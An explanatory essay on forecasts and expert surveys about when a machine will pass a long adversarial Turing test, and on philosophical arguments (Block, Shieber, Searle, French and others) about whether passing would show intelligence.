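The median forecast dates are 2028 for the silver test and 2033 for general AI, five years apart, but the median forecast of the gap between them is only 1.3 years. This would happen if forecasters were unsure when both would arrive but thought that one would usually follow soon after the other. The gap forecast also comes from only 41 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the date of the first general AI system, and the two groups may have meant different things by AGI. Adding 1.3 years to a forecast date for the silver test is therefore a poor way to estimate when general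 AI will arrive.

Platforms can also seem to disagree about general AI merely because one reports a mean and another a median. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of Metaculus's question had an expected year of 2036, with only 23 traders. Two months later, Metaculus's median was February 2033. The expected year is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can raise considerably. The quartiles of Metaculus's June forecast were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041. If the average dates within the four quarters of that forecast were 2028, 2031, 2037 and 2055, its mean would be about 2038, five years after its median and slightly later than Manifold's figure.

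In October 2025, the median forecast for a machine passing the long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029, and Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was June 2033. These medians suggest that forecasters expected a machine to withstand two hours of questioning by AI experts about four years before one system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions for general AI. They could still think that a machine able to pass the test would already be general in some weaker sense.

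## What expert surveys say

Few surveys of AI experts cover when a machine will pass a Turing test. In a 2009 survey, the median answer was 2040. A 2022 forecasting tournament used a two-hour adversarial test as one of four conditions for "advanced AI", and its experts' median date for meeting all four was 2046. Newer and larger surveys cover general or human-level AI instead, which requires much more than conversation.

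### The 2009 survey

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Eleven came from universities, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

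The survey in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked about four milestones. One was passing the Turing test, which meant talking so convincingly that people would take the machine for a human. The others were matching a third-grade pupil at solving problems, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize and exceeding human intelligence.

Participants gave a best guess for each milestone and dates for several levels of confidence. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, which runs its own surveys of AI researchers, gives the median dates for passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. A blog post about the results, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that 15 of the 21 participants expected a pass by the 2040s.

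The survey's participants may not all have had the same test in mind. When some asked what "Turing test" meant, the researchers told them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. But the survey apparently set no rules for judges, foils or pass marks, so it is hard to say whether the forecasts have already come true. GPT-4.5's five-minute games would count as a pass under some readings of the question, and the longer Finnish games would count under more of them.

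Participants also disagreed about which milestone would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another pointed out that it also has to fake human irrationality and emotions. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend time and money teaching a machine to do this. But the disguise turned out to take little effort, at least for a short conversation, because a persona prompt supplied much of it.

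### The two-hour test in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

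Rose Hadshar and the institute describe the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). One question asked when developers would train, test and publicly reveal a single system that met four conditions. These were close to Metaculus's conditions for the first general AI system, including the two-hour adversarial test, but the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* replaced the model car, so the system didn't need a robot body. These were the median forecasts:

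| Forecasters | Number | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

The two-hour test is one of the four conditions, so a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that one system will meet all four by 2046 must give at least a 50% chance that a system will pass the test by then. If forecasters were consistent, the experts' median date for the test alone would be no later than 2046, and the superforecasters' no later than 2060. Both dates could be much earlier if forecasters expected another condition to take longer. One team argued that a machine might meet the Turing-test requirement within a decade if language models kept improving at their recent pace. Members of that team who expected later dates pointed to about 75 years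 of AI predictions that had often been too optimistic.

The teams also used other people's forecasts as evidence, including Metaculus's medians and an earlier AI Impacts survey. Agreement among these sources would not be independent confirmation, because the forecasters had read each other's numbers.

### Surveys about general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets both of these conditions:

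- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

To meet this definition, a machine would have to do its job better than most professionals, whether the job is tax law, structural engineering or film editing. Small talk about the job can be enough to pass a Turing test. Unlike in a Turing test, though, the machine would not have to hide that it is an AI. A footnote in the same article sets a higher standard, top human performance, on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

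The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. If one forecaster held all the median expert views, the overall chance by 2050 would be only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The chance would reach 50% in the year when the conditional probability reached

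0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median would be about 2057 or 2058.

The question is also about what panellists will agree on. Someone could expect AGI in 2040 and still think the panel would argue about it for another five years. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier report after critics objected that it had presented predictions about the panel's views as probabilities of the events themselves.

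AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is broader than the panel's because it includes physical work, such as plumbing and surgery. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers AI Impacts' latest survey, conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042.

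| Survey | Answers from | What has to happen | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | A machine passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| Tournament, described by Hadshar | 2022 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial test and meets three other conditions | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
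| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier than the panel's, even though its definition should take longer to meet. It requires AI to do every task, including physical ones, while the panel's requires AI only to outperform most professionals at desk work.

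### Sensitivity to wording

AI Impacts' two questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, produced forecasts 56 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to automate every occupation. Read literally, the questions imply that the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

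This may be because "every task" makes researchers think of benchmarks, while "occupation" makes them think of particular people, such as a nurse or a priest, and everything that might keep those people employed. In the previous round, AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

The 2022 tournament had a similar discrepancy. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. The superforecasters had earlier given a 50% chance that AI would meet the four conditions that included the two-hour Turing test by 2060, and the experts had given the same chance by 2046. The later survey had more respondents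 and gave them no incentive to be accurate, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the forecasters seem to have thought that replacing human labour was much harder than passing the test, answering questions, programming and playing a video game.

Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a curve to each person's dates and probabilities, then combining the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls. In an invented example, three of five respondents give a 40% chance by 2040 and 50% by 2050, while the other two are certain of success by 2040. The median respondent reaches 50% in 2050, but the average probability for 2040 is already 64%, so the averaged curve would reach 50% before 2040.

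### Who answers

AI Impacts thinks the attendees of AGI-09, a conference on building general AI, were probably unusually optimistic about how soon it would arrive. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on general AI, 41% said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That is a harder task than passing a Turing test, so the difference between the two groups' forecasts is probably not due only to who was surveyed.

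For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, the results are biased despite the large sample.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. This could make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than company researchers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys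 may attract people who are optimistic about their field, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

Building AI systems does not make someone an expert on Turing tests. Knowing how judges question candidates and how the human foils behave would help in forecasting a long test, but few AI researchers study either.

### The age of the answers

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts collected its latest answers before Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 passed a three-party test. Both sets of answers therefore predate evidence that a forecaster would now want to consider.

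Expert forecasts can change quickly. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording is unlikely to explain the 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023. Subtracting a few more years to update the 2042 figure would still be a mistake, because nobody knows how the same researchers would answer now.

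The spring 2026 panel is much more recent, but there are signs that it was too cautious about near-term progress. The organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80% success took about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Progress on software tasks may not carry over to every profession, so this doesn't prove that 2050 is too late.

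### Doubts about current methods

A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power. The result doesn't measure when respondents expect AGI to arrive, because those who doubt scaling may still expect a better method soon.

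In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 43.7% expected it within five years, and another 22.3% thought it already existed. These percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 19 respondents thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

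Neither survey included a question on whether current methods are enough to pass a two-hour Turing test. A respondent could reasonably think these methods are enough to imitate a person in conversation but not to do every professional's job.

### From general AI to a two-hour conversation

A forecast date for general AI cannot be converted into a date when a machine will pass a long adversarial Turing test. AGI as the panel defines it could do almost every desk job and still be obvious to a judge, because most occupations do not involve impersonating someone. AI Impacts' "every task", taken literally, includes working as a paid foil in such a test, so a machine that met that definition should be able to pass, though someone would still have to hold the test. A machine might also pass long before it met either definition.

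The tournament gives the latest date its forecasters could consistently have expected, but it comes from fewer than 60 people in 2022. For its experts, that date was 2046. That limit is consistent with Metaculus's October 2025 median of May 2029 for the long, informed, adversarial test, but it would be equally consistent with a median of 2040.

A new survey could ask researchers directly about a two-hour test with written rules. It would need separate questions on when a machine could pass and when someone will hold the test. It could also ask whether a machine has already passed a five-minute three-party test, to see how many respondents know the existing results.

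## Whether indistinguishable conversation would prove intelligence

People care when a machine will pass a long Turing test mostly because they think a pass would show that the machine is intelligent. The reasoning behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In an unrestricted conversation, a judge can test almost any intellectual ability.
2. The judge would expose a machine that lacked these abilities.
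3. The judges did not expose this machine.
4. The machine therefore has these abilities.

The third premise is a test result, and how far to trust it is a statistical question. Most philosophical objections concern either the second premise or the step from having the abilities to being intelligent, which the list leaves out. In this debate, "intelligent" usually means able to think at all, rather than cleverer than most people.

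### The case for the argument

Turing defended the first premise by saying that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour. His best example is an imagined oral exam on a sonnet the candidate has written, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The candidate answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

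These short answers draw on knowledge of metre, flattery and how people use an ordinary phrase. A program with stored remarks about poetry would struggle to produce them, because each question depends on the previous answer.

Turing was replying to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to check would be to be that person. People normally assume from others' behaviour that they think, and Turing proposed treating machines the same way. The comparison is imperfect because people also know that others have brains and life histories like their own, so judging whether a machine thinks has to depend more on its behaviour.

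The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the second premise in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* He argued that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, so a short conversation can quickly test a vast range of abilities. He compared it with a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will almost certainly offer much else, though they are not what makes it great. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians and borrowing a painting, but only if it knew what was on the list.

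One of Dennett's examples of a good probe is a sentence about a committee that refused a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. A reader has to know something about committees and protesters to see that "they" means the group, and that it would mean the committee if "advocated" were changed to "feared". Researchers later turned puzzles of this kind into a standard benchmark, which let developers prepare for them. The quick probe works only as long as the judge's questions are hard to predict.

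Kurzweil expected the bet to settle something important for a similar reason. He thinks a machine needs human-level intelligence to get past a competent judge, because the judge can jump between subjects and quickly touch on every part of human knowledge. He adds that the machine has a harder job than the human foil, who can talk about a real life. The machine has to invent one and keep it consistent, which most people would find difficult.

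### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

The boldest reading of the Turing test defines intelligence as passing the test, so a machine is intelligent if and only if it passes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objects that this makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could ask whether a machine had failed for an irrelevant reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. A judge could expose it by asking "Are you a machine?", however intelligent it was.

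Turing did not define intelligence as indistinguishable conversation. He accepted that machines might think very differently from people and therefore fail the test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said that passing was not the same as thinking, but close enough to be worth discussing.

A more modest reading treats a pass as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so some intelligent things may fail. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement over this reading by comparing intelligence with a cold and with fluency in Italian. People who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, which a child can fake to stay off school because a real cold has a hidden cause as well as symptoms. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect Italian because anyone who can speak like that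 is fluent.

Even on the second view, a single good conversation is not enough for intelligence, since a monkey hitting keys at random could conceivably type one. Block therefore gives his opponents a better version of the view, in which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the judge might say, including questions the judge never asks. Whether a machine is intelligent then no longer depends on the judges' skill, because it can have this capacity even if nobody recognises it.

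The philosopher James Moor proposed the weakest of the three readings in 1976, that a pass is good evidence of thought, though later discoveries could overturn that evidence. As Shieber recounts, Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that the machine's following a computational procedure was a better explanation of its behaviour. Moor answered that thinking explained the behaviour at least as well. Stalker's reply seems to assume that the two explanations compete. But a neuroscientist might one day explain every word of a conversation by the firing of neurons, and nobody would conclude that the speaker had not been thinking.

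If a pass is evidence, its strength depends on how often a machine without the abilities would pass. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the machine has the abilities. Let *a* be the chance that a machine with them passes, and *b* the chance that a machine without them passes. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(abilities, given a pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of being capable before the test, and thinks a capable machine would pass 60% of the time. A pass raises that 10% to only 18% if an incapable machine would pass 30% of the time, but to 87% if an incapable machine would pass 1% of the time. The second premise amounts to the claim that *b*, an incapable machine's chance of passing, is very small.

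### Block's table of answers

In his best-known objection, Block imagines a machine that would pass every time although it cannot think. A large team of programmers writes out every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at a teletype.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and sends the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but only by looking things up. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each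 one's moves against the other, so that his games look brilliant even though the skill isn't his.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956. Pruss (2024) argues similarly that we can know without an experiment that a machine could pass. He starts from a typical person, Alice, who wins about half her games against other people, and considers the answers she would give to each possible series of questions.

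The table would be enormous. Block takes a figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which he admits is arbitrary, and supposes that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations with *n* sentences is then

(10¹⁵)^*n* = 10^(15*n*)

| Sentences | Possible conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 100 (about an hour) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| 200 (about two hours) | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |

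Each extra sentence multiplies the total by a quadrillion. By the sixth, there are more conversations than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of the conversations in the table would make no sense or repeat long stretches of one another, so Block also describes a smaller version, which stores one reply to each sequence of sentences the judge could have written so far. If the judge writes half of the 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, this version needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which is still far too many to store.

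Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Since he can describe one without contradiction, the word must mean something else. He also speculated that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head.

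### How long a real table could last

Shieber accepts that Block has refuted the definition. He then asks whether a machine that really passed could have used a lookup table, and answers by working out how much information the universe could hold.

English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, a conversation therefore carries about 16.7 bits per second, and the number of possible conversations doubles every 0.06 seconds. A table that stores *S* bits can cover every conversation only up to a length of about

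*t* = log₂(*S*) / 16.7 seconds

Shieber first supposed that each of the smallest meaningful volumes of space could store one bit, and rounded the total for the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a table this large would cover about 670 bits, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The estimate therefore hardly depends on the physics. Adding 1,000 zeros to the storage capacity would extend the conversation to only about 800 words, still less than five minutes. He also argues that Block's infinitely divisible matter would not help, because under current theory a region can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever its matter consists of.

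Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation by requiring the table to be close enough for light to make the round trip during the test. An answer stored farther away would arrive too late to be used.

| Where the table is stored | Longest spoken test it could cover |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal delay | 36.6 seconds |
| Close enough for a round trip at the speed of light | 26.9 seconds |
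| The same, with a tighter physical limit on information | 18.0 seconds |
| A sphere with a one-mile radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting only a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all".

These figures are for speech, and people type more slowly. If they type 40 words a minute and the table only has to cover the judge's half of the conversation, each limit becomes ten times longer. The universe-sized table would then last about six minutes and the 18-second table about three. Six minutes is slightly longer than Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but both limits fall far short of two hours. A judge could also exhaust the table faster by typing gibberish, because random letters carry about 4.7 bits each, nearly five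 times as much as letters in ordinary English, and the table would need a sensible response to every string.

The same formula shows that the language models that have passed short tests did not use such a table. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover only about 43 characters of conversation, or nine words. A model may still reuse memorised phrases, but it has to combine them to suit the question.

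### From a sample of questions to a general capacity

The physical limit means that no real machine could store an answer to everything. But a machine with a small table of answers could still pass if the judge happened to ask only questions the table covered. To deal with this possibility, Shieber borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random questions, with a risk of error that both can calculate.

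He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Likewise, suppose a machine could respond sensibly to less than half of all possible series of questions. If a judge picks *k* series at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than

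e^(−*k*/16)

For 100 series, this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000, about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that did this well would therefore almost certainly have the general capacity, and a machine with that capacity could not be using a table.

The weak point is the random choice, because human judges don't pick their questions at random from everything they could say. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, and winning any number of such games shows little about a machine's other abilities. Shieber notes that judges can in theory do better than random questioning by following up on what they have learned, but they have to be trying to find the machine's limits.

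His comparison also shows why a transcript is weaker evidence for readers than the conversation was for the judge. Only the judge knows whether he or she chose the questions freely. A judge who had secretly agreed to ask what the machine was ready for would produce an equally impressive transcript, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". Readers of published transcripts from a long test would therefore still have to trust its organisers.

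### What remains of Block's objection

Block's machine shows that "intelligent" does not simply mean "able to converse like an intelligent being". Shieber concedes this and claims only to have answered Block's argument against the test, not to have proved that the test works.

The practical part of Block's objection concerns machines smaller than the full table. The full-table machine always answers sensibly, but people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so Block suggests that a machine could match them with a modest store of conversations and tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation does not rule this out, because such a machine does not try to cover every question. Weintraub's program and Eugene Goostman both disguised their lapses in roughly this way, by playing a character. A judge can counter this by repeatedly asking about things the character ought to know.

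Block also doubted that passing without a giant table would prove intelligence. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It stores no conversations and could converse for a year as easily as for an hour. Block thought it arguably unintelligent, because it calculates physics instead of thinking about your question. This example is much less convincing than the table, because everything that happens in your brain when you think has a counterpart in the calculation. According to Shieber, Block later said that this part of his argument went too far.

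Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" in how a system processes information. He does not define this richness, and says he only needs one clear case that lacks it. One case is enough to refute a definition, but it gives little help in judging a system that is neither a lookup table nor a brain. To apply his standard, researchers would have to study how the system produces its answers, and a conversation provides only indirect evidence of that.

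### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made a more sweeping objection in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes of the symbols against the rules and passes out symbols that are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker. Searle understands none of it, and he argues that a computer running the same program would not understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

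The usual response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though he doesn't. In the same way, a person can understand English even though no single neuron in their brain does.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. This doesn't settle the matter, because he could describe the conversation accurately if asked about it in Chinese, but would have no idea what it had been about if asked in English. Defenders of the systems reply conclude that his head would contain two sets of abilities, and that he could report on only one of them.

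Intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Block describes William Lycan's suggestion that a person shrunk to the size of a molecule inside someone's brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they added up to an experience. Searle's example also makes the program seem much simpler than it would have to be. A model the size of Llama 3.1 needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce each word or part of a word. A man working by hand at one operation per second would need about 26,000 years to produce each one. Searle would be right that speed is irrelevant in principle, but it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a process could amount to.

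Block takes a middle position, holding that a system that manipulates symbols can be intelligent, provided its internal states affect one another the way ours do. Shieber regards Searle's view that no symbol-manipulating system could be intelligent as an article of faith.

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepts the first three premises and their conclusion. The room answers every question well, so it has whatever abilities the judge can test, and Searle denies only that it understands. His objection therefore matters little to whether a machine could do a lawyer's or a programmer's work, but a great deal to whether it has a mind.

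### Deception and the judge

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test in their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, mainly because they thought it was a bad goal. Shieber summarizes several of their arguments in his introduction to the 2004 collection. Researchers trying to pass the test have to copy human quirks that have nothing to do with intelligence. The test has no useful notion of a near miss, so researchers can't learn from a failure what to fix. And success would produce an artificial human, which isn't needed because there are already plenty of people.

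A machine that answers too quickly or knows too much also has to hide it, as in Turing's example of a machine that answers an addition problem slowly and gets it wrong. Hayes and Ford think a science of intelligence should not reward machines for hiding their abilities.

This is convincing advice to researchers, but it has little bearing on what a pass would show. A machine that hides its skill at arithmetic still has that skill. Knowing when to hide it also takes some understanding of what people find suspicious, unless researchers wrote the disguise into a persona prompt.

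Hayes and Ford also object that the standard for passing changes as judges learn. Block makes a related point, asking how the gullibility of interrogators could affect whether a machine thinks. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines intelligence by the test, but a smaller one for someone who treats a pass as evidence, because evidence often depends on the skill of the person who collects it, even though the fact being investigated does not.

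The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply to the complaint that the test is too easy because ELIZA fooled people. Those people were just chatting and weren't trying to detect a machine. If a program repeatedly went undetected when questioned by someone who knew that one of the candidates was a machine, that would be at least an initial reason to think it intelligent. "Initial" seems right, because a judge who knows this may still ask poor questions.

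### French's seagulls

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test was too hard. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers cannot agree on what flight is, so they decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and aeroplanes all fail. French thought Turing had produced a test for thinking like a human, much as the islanders had produced one for flying like a seagull.

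French also described how a judge could exploit this. The judge asks candidates to rate odd suggestions from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, a grand piano as a wheelbarrow or dry leaves as a hiding place. People answer from a lifetime of mostly unconscious associations between words, sounds and physical experience, not from answers they have learned. A judge who has surveyed people beforehand knows what ratings to expect. He thought only something that had experienced the world as humans do could match them.

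The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that none of this counts against Turing's claim, because Turing said only that a machine that passes is intelligent, not that every intelligent machine will pass. The reply is correct, and French's argument even makes a pass more impressive. But because an intelligent machine may fail, a failure is very weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, and treating a failed two-hour test as proof that it cannot think repeats the islanders' mistake.

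French's prediction that a machine without human experience would fail seems less likely to hold than it did in 1990. Language models learn from text by millions of people, which contains many traces of the associations he had in mind. Judges in Zhang and colleagues' language tasks found machines hardest to spot by their word associations, but the judges had no survey of human answers for comparison, so this did not test French's method.

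His method is also hard to use in a three-party test, because the human foil is one person, whose ratings may be far from the average. A machine that always gave the average answer would match the survey better than the foil did. The judge would have to ask dozens of these questions and look at how the answers varied, and five minutes is too short for that.

### Kapor's doubts and Kurzweil's answers

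Kapor bet against the machine for reasons close to French's. He argued that people have bodies, and that their senses and emotions shape everything they think. Most of what they know about being human they have never put into words, and perhaps couldn't. A machine that learned from books would therefore lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about experiences that every person has had.

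Kapor's argument supports the second premise, although he meant it as a reason to expect machines to fail. If a judge can detect the lack of a body and emotions, a pass would show either that the machine had acquired something equivalent or that Kapor had been wrong about what the test requires.

Kurzweil answered each of his points. He wrote that machines will have bodies, either physical or simulated in virtual environments. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning and called it the most complex thing that people do. But he saw no reason why researchers could not work out how the brain produces emotion and build a machine that works the same way. On consciousness, he distinguished the ability to reflect on oneself, which shows in conversation, from having any inner experience. Only the first matters for the bet, because the test measures performance.

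The short tests went roughly as Kurzweil expected, but for reasons that neither he nor Kapor gave. The models that passed had no bodies and were not built by copying the brain. They learned mainly from text, which Kapor had thought could not be enough. Yet questions about human experience were among the least useful that Jones and Bergen's judges asked. Kapor may have underestimated how much tacit knowledge writing contains, or the judges may have asked questions with familiar answers. A better test of Kapor's claim would be to ask how to get a wet dog out of a small car, then ask several more questions about what goes wrong.

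### What a longer, informed test would strengthen

More time and better judges would strengthen the second premise most. A judge with two hours can change the subject often, return to earlier answers and keep pressing after a vague reply. A judge who knows how current systems fail will also test more than small talk. Both make it less likely that a machine could pass by playing a character and using tricks, which lowers *b* in the formula above. A conversation of that length already rules out the table of answers.

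The two-hour length does less to support the first premise. It leaves room for more subjects, but some intellectual abilities take longer than that to show. A judge cannot find out in an afternoon whether the machine could learn a trade over six months or notice, three weeks into a project, that the plan was wrong. Dennett would expect a machine that converses so well to manage these things too. His expectation about which abilities go together comes from experience with people, and a machine that acquired its abilities in another way might have a different combination of them.

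The third premise depends on the number of judges and games rather than on the length of each conversation. A long test may be worse for this premise, because it costs so much that organisers will run fewer games.

No amount of questioning can answer Searle's objection, because he assumes that his room gives perfect answers. Nor can questioning refute Block's claim that intelligence depends on the process behind the answers, although a long test would exclude the crudest processes. A harder test makes French's problem worse, because expert judges who look for any difference from a human will catch more machines, including some that can do everything the judges ask except seem human.

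## What the results so far show about general intelligence

A language model can pass a short Turing test while lacking abilities that most people have. The judges in these tests mostly made small talk, so they learned more about how a candidate writes than about what it can do. Some researchers nevertheless argue that current systems already have general intelligence. They rely mainly on the models' performance in mathematics, science and programming, and only a little on the Turing results.

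### Win rates and ability

Win rates in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games did not measure ability. New instructions for the same system made a large difference, and a much more capable system did not always win more often. GPT-4o with minimal instructions won 21% of its games, and ELIZA won 23%. GPT-4o can write working programs and answer questions on almost any subject, while ELIZA mostly turns people's own words into questions. Given the number of games, GPT-4o's true win rate could be eight or nine points higher than ELIZA's, but that would still be a small lead for such a large difference in ability.

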